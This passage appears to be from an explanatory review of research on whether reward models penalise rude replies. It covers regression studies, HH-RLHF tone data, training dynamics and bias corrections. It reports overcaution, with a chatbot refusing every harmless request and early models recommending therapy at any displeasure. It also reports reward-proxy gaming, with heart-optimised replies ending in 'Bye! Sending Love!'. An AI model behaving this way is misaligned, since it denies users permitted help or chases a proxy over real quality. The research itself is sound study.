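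### Association and cause

Suppose a reward model subtracts one point for unhelpfulness and nothing for rudeness. If 80% of the rude answers in a dataset are unhelpful, compared with 30% of the polite ones, the rude answers will score half a point lower on average, which could easily be mistaken for a penalty for rudeness.

The usual remedy is regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. In this example, it would in effect compare rude and polite answers that are equally helpful, and would correctly show no penalty for rudeness. But regression can only control for features that someone has measured. If the rude answers are also careless and nobody measured carelessness, the estimate for rudeness will include some of the penalty for carelessness.

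Nor does a weak overall link between politeness and reward scores show that a reward model tolerates insults. The model might penalise every insult heavily, but if only one response in 10,000 contains an insult, politeness will explain almost none of the variation in scores.

### Reward scores before and after training on HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used regression to study what two OpenAssistant reward models had learned. The models' architecture and training data match OpenAssistant's descriptions of v1 and v2, so they are almost certainly the two models used in the direct test. Only v2 was trained on HH-RLHF.

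The analysis had three steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, read both texts in each of 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs and marked 19 features as present or absent. Two of these, harmlessness and helpfulness, are what Anthropic collected the data to teach. The other 17, which include eloquence and positive sentiment, are "spoiler features" that a reward model might learn by accident.
2. Each reward model scored every text.
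3. For each model, a regression estimated how many points each feature adds to the score:

score = baseline for the prompt + β₁ × (feature 1 present) + β₂ × (feature 2 present) + … + error

A coefficient β of 2 means that texts with the feature score two points higher than texts without it, if the prompt and the other measured features are the same. The table shows some of the results beside the two models' rude win rates.

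| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Coefficient for eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Range of scores | −6.9 to 7.1 | −8.5 to 6.2 |
| Agreement with the human choice in HH-RLHF | 57% | 74% |
| Rude win rate in the direct test | 0.51 | 0.56 |

v1 gave harmless texts slightly lower scores than harmful ones. v2 gave them scores about two points higher, which is a large difference on a scale of about 15 points. Yet v2 was no less likely than v1 to prefer "What the hell do you mean?"

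With 110 pairs, we can't rule out a modest improvement, but a drop in the rude win rate to near LlamaSW's 0.15 is very unlikely. If the two models' rude wins overlapped as little as possible, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 0.13 to a rise of about 0.23.

So a reward model can learn a good deal about harmlessness without learning courtesy. Adding "the hell" to an evasive reply doesn't make it harmful, so GPT-4 Turbo would presumably have marked both versions as harmless. If it did, the coefficient of 2.09 doesn't indicate which version should score higher.

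The coefficients also can't rule out that v2 learned both to penalise swearing and to reward disapproval, and that the two effects cancel out in these pairs.

### Positive sentiment

Positive sentiment is the closest to politeness of the features that Revel and colleagues discuss. It had one of the five largest effects on v2's scores, along with harmlessness, protecting privacy, helpfulness and eloquence. They also report that v2 learned to emphasise sentiment more than v1 did, although they say the same about eloquence, whose coefficient fell.

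Sentiment is an imperfect substitute for politeness. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is polite but fairly negative, while "Great news, genius, your shirt is ruined" sounds cheerful but is rude. A reward model that gives higher scores to positive sentiment might well penalise an angry insult but not sarcasm.

Revel and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the texts' tone. They instructed Mistral 7B, a small open language model, to rewrite a random 1% of the pairs (about 1,600) in a different style while keeping the meaning. v2's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. They then had GPT-4 Turbo label the new versions and used another regression to test whether changes in the labels predicted new mistakes by v2.

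Only changes in sentiment were statistically significant:

- If the chosen response became less positive, the odds of a new mistake were 1.13 times as high.
- If the rejected response became more positive, they were 1.12 times as high. (The paper's wording attributes this result to the chosen response too, but its notation refers to the rejected one, which also makes more sense.)

Both results are what we would expect if v2 rewards positive sentiment, but they are small. If the chance of a new mistake were 10%, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise it to about 11%.

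This test is closer to an experiment than the first regression, because Revel and colleagues changed the texts. But which responses became more or less positive depended on Mistral, which could also have changed other things in them. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had instructed Mistral to make a random half of the responses sound more positive and the other half less positive.

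### What predicts a correct choice

*SEAL* relates features to scores, while *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) relates them to accuracy, which is how often a reward model picks the response that a person preferred. If a reward model consistently favours polite responses, it should be more accurate when people chose the politer response than when they chose the ruder one.

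The study used two datasets in which people talked to chatbots and chose between responses. PRISM has votes from about 1,400 people in 38 countries on responses from 21 chatbots. From the other dataset, called COMMUNITY in the paper, the study used votes from about 770 English-speaking participants in India and the United States, all on responses from one chatbot, Llama-3.3-70B.

For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, all starting from a small Llama model with about a billion parameters. Each pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and missing from that of the other five. The researchers measured accuracy on each pair in two ways, as the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the person's choice, and as the same average for the five models not trained on it.

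They then measured 84 features of each response, including four politeness scores from Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that rates text as impolite, neutral, somewhat polite or polite. They trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' accuracy from the differences between the two responses, along with information about the users and conversations. Finally, they used a method called SHAP to calculate how far each feature moved each prediction above or below the average.

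The table gives the average size of that push for several groups of features. The numbers are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Group of features | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | COMMUNITY, seen pairs | COMMUNITY, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
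| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Emotions | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

(User margin is how much more people liked the chosen response than the rejected one. In COMMUNITY, the researchers had to estimate it from cases where several people saw the same prompt.)

Politeness matters much less here than length, the user margin or the identity of the chatbot. On unseen PRISM pairs, length and complexity had about seven times as much influence as politeness.

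Politeness appears more important on a second measure. On COMMUNITY, the politeness features alone accounted for 11% of the variation in accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 1% for length and complexity and 13% for the user margin. On PRISM, they accounted for almost none. Politeness may overlap with other features in COMMUNITY, so that SHAP attributes some of its contribution to them.

The results for chatbot identity illustrate why association isn't cause. The reward models in PRISM strongly favoured the chatbots that people tended to prefer, apparently by detecting their style. If a weak chatbot was also curt, its curt responses would usually lose, even if neither the voters nor the reward model penalised curtness.

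### The impolite category

Within the politeness group, the "impolite" score had an average influence of 0.03 on unseen pairs in both datasets. In PRISM, the more impolite the chosen response was compared with the rejected one, the less accurate the reward models were. The correlation between the difference in impoliteness and its effect on the prediction was −0.90. This suggests that the reward models had learned to favour the less impolite response, so they made more mistakes when a person preferred the more impolite one.

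After training on a pair, the reward models made that kind of mistake less often, and the influence of impoliteness fell to 0.01. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same pattern with length. Their reward models applied a simple rule, such as "longer is better", to new pairs and memorised the exceptions in the training data.

In COMMUNITY, impoliteness was not clearly associated with higher or lower accuracy, but the reward models were more accurate on unseen pairs when the chosen response had the higher "polite" score. Both datasets therefore provide some evidence that these reward models favour politeness. The evidence on related emotions is less consistent. In PRISM, accuracy was lower when the chosen response was angrier, as we might expect, but slightly higher when it expressed more disgust.

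We shouldn't conclude from the small numbers that reward models hardly react to insults, for two reasons.

First, the classifier gives every response, even a civil one, an impoliteness score. The two scores differed in more than 99.9% of pairs, and most of those pairs must contain two civil responses. The result therefore mainly shows how reward models handle slight differences in courtesy.

Second, averages can hide the influence of rare features. PRISM marks responses that break a safety policy, but the two responses differ on this mark in only 0.57% of pairs, and its average influence rounds to 0.00. In the unseen pairs where the responses did differ on it, the mark typically ranked about fourth in importance, ahead of nearly all the other features. Open insults could also have little influence on average but matter much more in the few pairs where only one response contains them.

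Verhoeven and colleagues say they found associations, not causes. Their results also come from small reward models they trained themselves, with accuracies of 63% on PRISM and 69% on COMMUNITY. A partial repeat on PRISM with a model three times as large gave similar results, but it used none of the five models in the direct test.

### Polite and rude text in HH-RLHF

If the people who made the choices in HH-RLHF rarely penalised rudeness, a reward model trained on those choices would be unlikely to learn to penalise it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) compared the tone of the chosen and rejected texts in this dataset.

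The study found that politeness markers were almost equally common in the chosen and rejected texts, and that the difference in positive sentiment was also negligible. The correlation between the number of markers and being chosen was −0.007, so the chosen texts had about 0.014 standard deviations fewer markers. For positive sentiment, the correlation was 0.017, so the chosen texts were about 0.034 standard deviations more positive.

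The researchers also ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on a sample of responses. Most scores were close to zero for both chosen and rejected responses, but rejected responses got high scores more often. In an analysis of emotions, rejected responses showed slightly more anger, and chosen ones slightly more joy and love. People therefore seem to have penalised hostile language a little, although toxicity and anger aren't the same as rudeness. A response can express anger at an injustice without being rude to the user.

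These comparisons probably understate the differences. The chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF are whole conversations that are identical until the last reply. Oprea and Bâra report that chosen "responses" average 956 characters, only 16 more than rejected ones, which suggests that they included the shared part of the conversation, at least when measuring length.

In one example, a user asks for pranks with a pen, and the chatbot suggests several crude sexual ones. The user complains that some of them don't involve pens. In the chosen reply, the chatbot apologises but wrongly insists that they do. In the rejected reply, it suggests another crude prank. The final replies differ in tone, but both conversations include the earlier crude suggestions, so both would look crude if we measured them in full.

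Discourtesy can also appear in a conversation before the replies being compared. *SEAL* (2024), the preprint of Revel and colleagues' paper, reproduces a conversation in which someone asks about putting bullet holes in a flag. The chatbot blames a language barrier and adds, "I don't think you understand what you're asking." This is condescending, but it comes before the two replies that the person compared, so it can't help a reward model learn which is better.

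A more useful count would include only the last replies and measure how often people chose the rude reply in pairs where exactly one reply is rude to the user. The total amount of rude text among the chosen responses is less informative, because some of those responses may have been chosen over something ruder.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for jargon suggest that a reward model might not be neutral about politeness even if polite and impolite responses won equally often in its training data.

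### A puzzling result about toxicity

Oprea and Bâra also fine-tuned ten language models to predict the human choices in HH-RLHF. With text alone, the best model, v2, picked the chosen response 72% of the time. Adding each response's toxicity score raised this to 78%, a bigger improvement than they got from adding length, refusals or similarity to the prompt. With all four features, accuracy reached 83%.

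If this is right, v2 was missing useful information about toxic language even though its input included every word, which would fit its poor performance on "the hell". But it is hard to see how a score that differs so little between chosen and rejected responses could help so much. Length alone also raised accuracy by three percentage points, although the chosen texts were only about three words longer on average. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the features help in combination with each other and with the text. That could be true, but I would put little weight on the result until someone else reproduces it.

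### Why civil pairs teach little about rudeness

Imagine a reward model with a single adjustable number, w, that it adds to the score of every rude response. A negative w is a penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each training pair changes w by an amount proportional to:

(1 − p) × (x_chosen − x_rejected)

Here p is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice, and x is 1 for a rude response and 0 for a civil one. There are three possibilities:

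- If both responses are civil, or both are rude, the second bracket is 0 and w doesn't change.
- If only the rejected response is rude, the bracket is −1 and w goes down.
- If only the chosen response is rude, the bracket is +1 and w goes up.

A dataset with a million civil pairs would therefore leave w wherever it started.

Fixing this might not take many informative pairs. Suppose that 100 pairs in a large dataset have exactly one rude response, that people rejected the rude one in 90 of them, and that the responses are otherwise equally good. The estimate of w would then be ln(10/90), or about −2.2, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.9 to −1.5. With only ten such pairs and nine rejections, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from about −4.3 to −0.1, so the reward model could easily end up with hardly any penalty for rudeness.

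Real reward models have a harder task because their input doesn't include a rudeness score. They have to learn that "you idiot", "shut up" and "what the hell" are all rude, even though the training data might include only the first two. How well they generalise probably depends on what the underlying language model has already learned about insults and expletives.

Association is also hard to separate from cause when training reward models, as it is when studying them. If the rude responses in the informative pairs are also unhelpful or harmful, a reward model can predict most of the rejections from those other faults without learning to penalise rudeness. The training data won't reveal this gap, because the model fits the human choices well and hasn't learned from minimal pairs, in which the responses differ only in rudeness.

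This seems especially likely for HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for harmlessness and helpfulness, the qualities the dataset was supposed to teach, did not distinguish the two responses in 73% of pairs. Pairs that differ in rudeness and little else must be much rarer.

The scarcity of such pairs could plausibly explain v2's rude win rate, but nobody has shown that it does. HH-RLHF should contain more rude replies than v1's training data, since some crowdworkers were trying to provoke toxic language, but v2 did no better than v1. Perhaps there were still too few informative pairs, or perhaps the rude replies were usually harmful as well. To find out, researchers could train several reward models on datasets that differ only in how many pairs have one rude response and whether that response is also harmful.

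## From reward scores to chatbot behaviour, and ways to correct the scores

A reward model that prefers "What the hell do you mean?" doesn't necessarily make a chatbot ruder. The policy model has to write such phrases at least occasionally, because training can only reward responses it produces. The bonus for rudeness also has to outweigh other differences between the responses, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has to be weak enough to allow the change.

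### Choosing the best of four answers

Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to the wine-stain question, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In the invented scores below, the reward model adds 0.2 points for "you idiot".

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "Blot it, then soak it in cold water." | 1.4 |
| "Blot it, you idiot, then soak it in cold water." | 1.6 |
| "Blot it, soak it in cold water with a little washing-up liquid, then wash it as usual." | 2.3 |
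| "Throw the shirt away." | −0.5 |

The third answer wins because its extra detail adds 0.9 points, while the insult adds only 0.2. If the chatbot hadn't written that answer, the user would have seen the insulting one. A small bonus for rudeness therefore matters most when the best answers are otherwise about equally good.

A reward model that penalises rudeness can still select a rude answer. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 points for "you idiot", but the only answer that mentions washing-up liquid is rude. That answer still scores 1.8 and beats the polite one, which scores 1.4. The user would then see the insult, even though this reward model could have a perfect rude win rate of 0.

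Best-of-n sampling can return a rude answer only if at least one of the n sampled answers is rude. If each answer is independently rude with probability q, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in 1,000, that is 0.4% for four answers and 6.2% for 64. So even if rude answers always scored highest, best-of-n sampling could make them at most n times as common.

Repeated training can raise the rate of rude answers much more, because each round starts from the policy model that the last round produced. If rude answers always won and the policy model learned to match the winners exactly, five rounds of best-of-four would raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 23% and then 64%. Real increases would be smaller, since rude answers often lose to better ones.

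### The drift penalty

In reinforcement learning, the usual goal is to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift. Drift here is a measure of how far the policy model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is a number that the developers choose. If training reached the best possible solution, the odds of the rude version against the polite one would be:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward margin / β)

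Suppose the starting model writes the rude version once for every 10,000 times it writes the polite one, and the reward model scores the rude version 0.5 higher. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the odds of the rude version rise by a factor of about 148, and it makes up about 1.5% of the two versions' combined output. With β halved to 0.05, the factor is about 22,000 and the share is 69%.

Real training usually stops well short of this solution. It also can't reinforce a phrase the model never produces, so an insult with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing would probably stay that rare whatever its score.

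### A reward for warmth

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains chatbots against reward models with different rude win rates and counts how often each chatbot is rude. Such an experiment would settle the matter. The closest experiment on tone concerns warmth. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", on a response.

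They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which differed only in the weight on the heart prediction: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, and their training used best-of-four sampling and a drift penalty.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love Reactions (hearts) by 9.7%, and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. When Han and colleagues read the responses, the most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Optimising too strongly for hearts could also make the model repeatedly end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation happily, so the reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts.

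Tone can therefore pass from a reward model to a chatbot even when other rewards carry much more weight and a drift penalty applies. But Han and colleagues judged the tone by reading examples and didn't measure it. Chatbots also write many friendly phrases and very few insults before this kind of training, so if a reward model scored insults highly, training would have far fewer examples to reinforce.

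### Rules against judgmental refusals

The earliest correction is also the only one aimed at rude wording. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted OpenAI's chatbots to refuse unsafe requests briefly and without lecturing the user. When a request called for a refusal, their ordinary reward model, trained on helpfulness comparisons, didn't separate perfect refusals from judgmental or otherwise flawed ones, or even from responses that contained the forbidden material.

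They left that reward model as it was and added a second source of reward:

1. They wrote 21 statements that are either true or false of a response. Three concern rudeness: that the response is judgmental ("That request is reprehensible"), insulting ("That's a stupid question") or threatening ("You will regret this").
2. A language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the response and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
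3. The total reward is the ordinary score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities and of a few categories built from them, such as "ideal".
4. To set the weights, the team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, including deliberately judgmental refusals, and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them correctly.

The next table shows how often medium-sized policy models refused in the ideal style when they should have refused firmly. Before reinforcement learning, each model learned from example responses, which also differed between models.

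| Example responses | Reward in reinforcement learning | Ideal refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Ordinary reward model | 0.0% |
| Helpful answers and ideal refusals | No reinforcement learning yet | 56.2% |
| Helpful answers and ideal refusals | Ordinary reward model | 0.0% |
| Helpful answers and ideal refusals | Ordinary reward model plus rules | 76.7% |
| Helpful answers | Ordinary reward model plus rules | 61.7% |
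| Helpful answers and human-labelled safety data | Reward model also trained on human safety labels | 93.8% |

The second, third and fourth rows come close to isolating the effect of the reward. The policy model had learned the ideal style from examples, and training against the ordinary reward model completely removed that style. With the rules added, the same training improved the model's style.

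The size of the reward also mattered. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, small weights produced 2.9% ideal refusals, and weights ten times as large produced 67.5%.

None of these figures measures how often replies were rude. An ideal refusal must include a short apology and nothing beyond the refusal, so even a courteous reply fails if it offers other help. In one example, a model trained only for helpfulness declined to explain how to make a bomb and offered help with something that "doesn't threaten people's safety and lives". Mu and colleagues label this refusal judgmental, but it is preachy rather than insulting.

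The rules also helped to grade the results, so the grader's mistakes could affect both the training and the evaluation. The largest grader was right about insults 99.2% of the time, but a grader that never reported an insult would probably have been right about 98% of the time. The smallest grader was right only 2% of the time, presumably because it answered "yes" to nearly everything, which would mean that only about 2% of the test responses contained an insult.

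Human labels produced better style than the rules, but also more refusals of harmless requests. When people evaluated the largest models, the model trained on human safety labels answered 85% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the model trained with rules.

### Repairs to the reward model itself

The other three repairs change the reward model's own scores. None has had a test on rudeness.

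| Repair | Features tested | General accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rules added to the reward (Mu and colleagues) | Judgmental, insulting and threatening refusals, together with other faults of style | 75.9% to 74.4% on MMLU, a knowledge test for the policy model |
| Retraining on counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Length, lists, jargon, flattering agreement, vagueness | Essentially unchanged on RewardBench |
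| Removing a direction (*One Bias After Another*) | Length, expressions of uncertainty, answer position, agreement with the user | 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1% on RewardBench 2, for the first three features |
| Retraining on failures found by search (*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*) | Wordiness, capital letters, repetition, misspelling | 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF, and 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, another safety dataset |

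The losses in accuracy are small, and some may be due to chance. The drops in the last row are about three and nine pairs out of 512.

To build counterfactual pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response to the rewritten one. Average miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four or five for lists and for flattering agreement. The reward models had not favoured either of these last two features more than people did, so the new pairs made them penalise both too much.

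For rudeness, it would probably be better to add the insult to a copy of the chosen response. In the one-number model from the previous section, a training pair changes the rudeness penalty in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model already gives to the right choice. If the chosen response leads the rejected one by 3 points before anyone adds an insult, 1 − p is only about 0.05. If the two responses differ only in the insult and the reward model scores them equally, 1 − p is 0.5, so the pair would change the penalty about ten times as much.

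**Removing a direction.** Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers. *One Bias After Another* averages these lists over responses that have a given feature and over responses that lack it. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space. The method then removes the part of each new response's representation that lies along this direction and computes the score from the rest, without retraining the model.

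For v2, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, although the direction came only from answers to maths problems. In best-of-64 sampling on maths questions, the correction slightly raised the average accuracy of the selected answers across five reward models, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

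Applied to rudeness without changes, this method would have the wrong aim, because deleting a direction makes a reward model indifferent to the feature. That might bring pythia's rude win rate down from 0.75 towards 0.5, but it might also push LlamaSW's up from 0.15. The fix is to subtract a penalty afterwards:

new score = score with the direction deleted − k × (position along the direction)

Suppose an insult moves a response 2 units along the rudeness direction, and each unit originally added 0.1 points to the score. Deleting the direction removes the 0.2-point bonus, and setting k to 0.25 turns it into a 0.5-point penalty. It is unknown whether rudeness has a single direction. Expletives may well have one, but sarcasm seems less likely to, since it depends on the meaning of the whole reply.

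**Failures found by search.** *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* searches for the reward model's mistakes without a preset list of features. A language model trained to give good responses writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing from its most likely options one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good response with an undeservedly low score. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, chooses options that raise the reward, to find bad responses with high scores. The method then retrains the reward model on its original data plus these failures.

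The search covered only the 5% of training pairs that were easiest for the reward model, but it made the retrained models more robust on average to the four kinds of edit in the table. Google's Gemini rated chatbots trained with the repaired scores as about as harmless as before or slightly more so, but nobody measured how polite they were.

In principle, the second language model could find "the hell" by itself. But the search sorts responses into good and bad, and "Blot it, you idiot, then soak it in cold water" is hard to classify because it contains both useful advice and an insult. The study's own illustration is similarly ambiguous. It shows a refusal with "DANGEROUS" and "BOMB" in capitals as a good response that deserves a higher score, although some users would feel that the chatbot was shouting at them.

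### Why not penalise every rude word?

The simplest correction would be to subtract points whenever a response contains an insult or expletive, but this would also lower the scores of good answers. Someone subtitling a film may need an accurate translation of an insult, and a novelist may want dialogue for a school bully. A student who asks for blunt feedback may welcome "This paragraph is dull, so cut it." In informal speech, an expletive can be friendly. Mire and colleagues found that reward models already tend to give lower scores to replies translated into African American Language, and a penalty on informal words could make that worse.

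Mu and colleagues' policy allows for some of this. Under it, the chatbot should comply with requests to classify, translate or summarise offensive material, and one of the policy's examples is a sentence about a dictionary's record of a slur. The rules on insults and threats apply only when the chatbot should refuse, so they don't penalise a villain's threats in a story. But they also don't penalise "Blot it, you idiot" as a reply to the wine-stain question, because the chatbot should answer that question.

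A narrower rule against insulting users who haven't invited it could cover both cases. The grader has the information it needs because it receives both the prompt and the response, but it would have to distinguish a requested roast from an unprovoked one.

Retraining carries the same risk if rude words appear only in the losing responses. OpenAI's team had this problem with refusals. Their first set of human safety labels included too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. Across the set, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. These labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the resulting chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation. To fix this, the team put a refusal among the low-rated responses to each harmless request.

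Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this at Anthropic, where many early policy models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

By analogy, a dataset meant to teach courtesy should include pairs in which the better response contains a rude word, such as a faithful translation paired with one that omits the insult. A simple penalty on rude words would probably be enough for a bank's customer-service chatbot, which has little reason to write dialogue for a bully.
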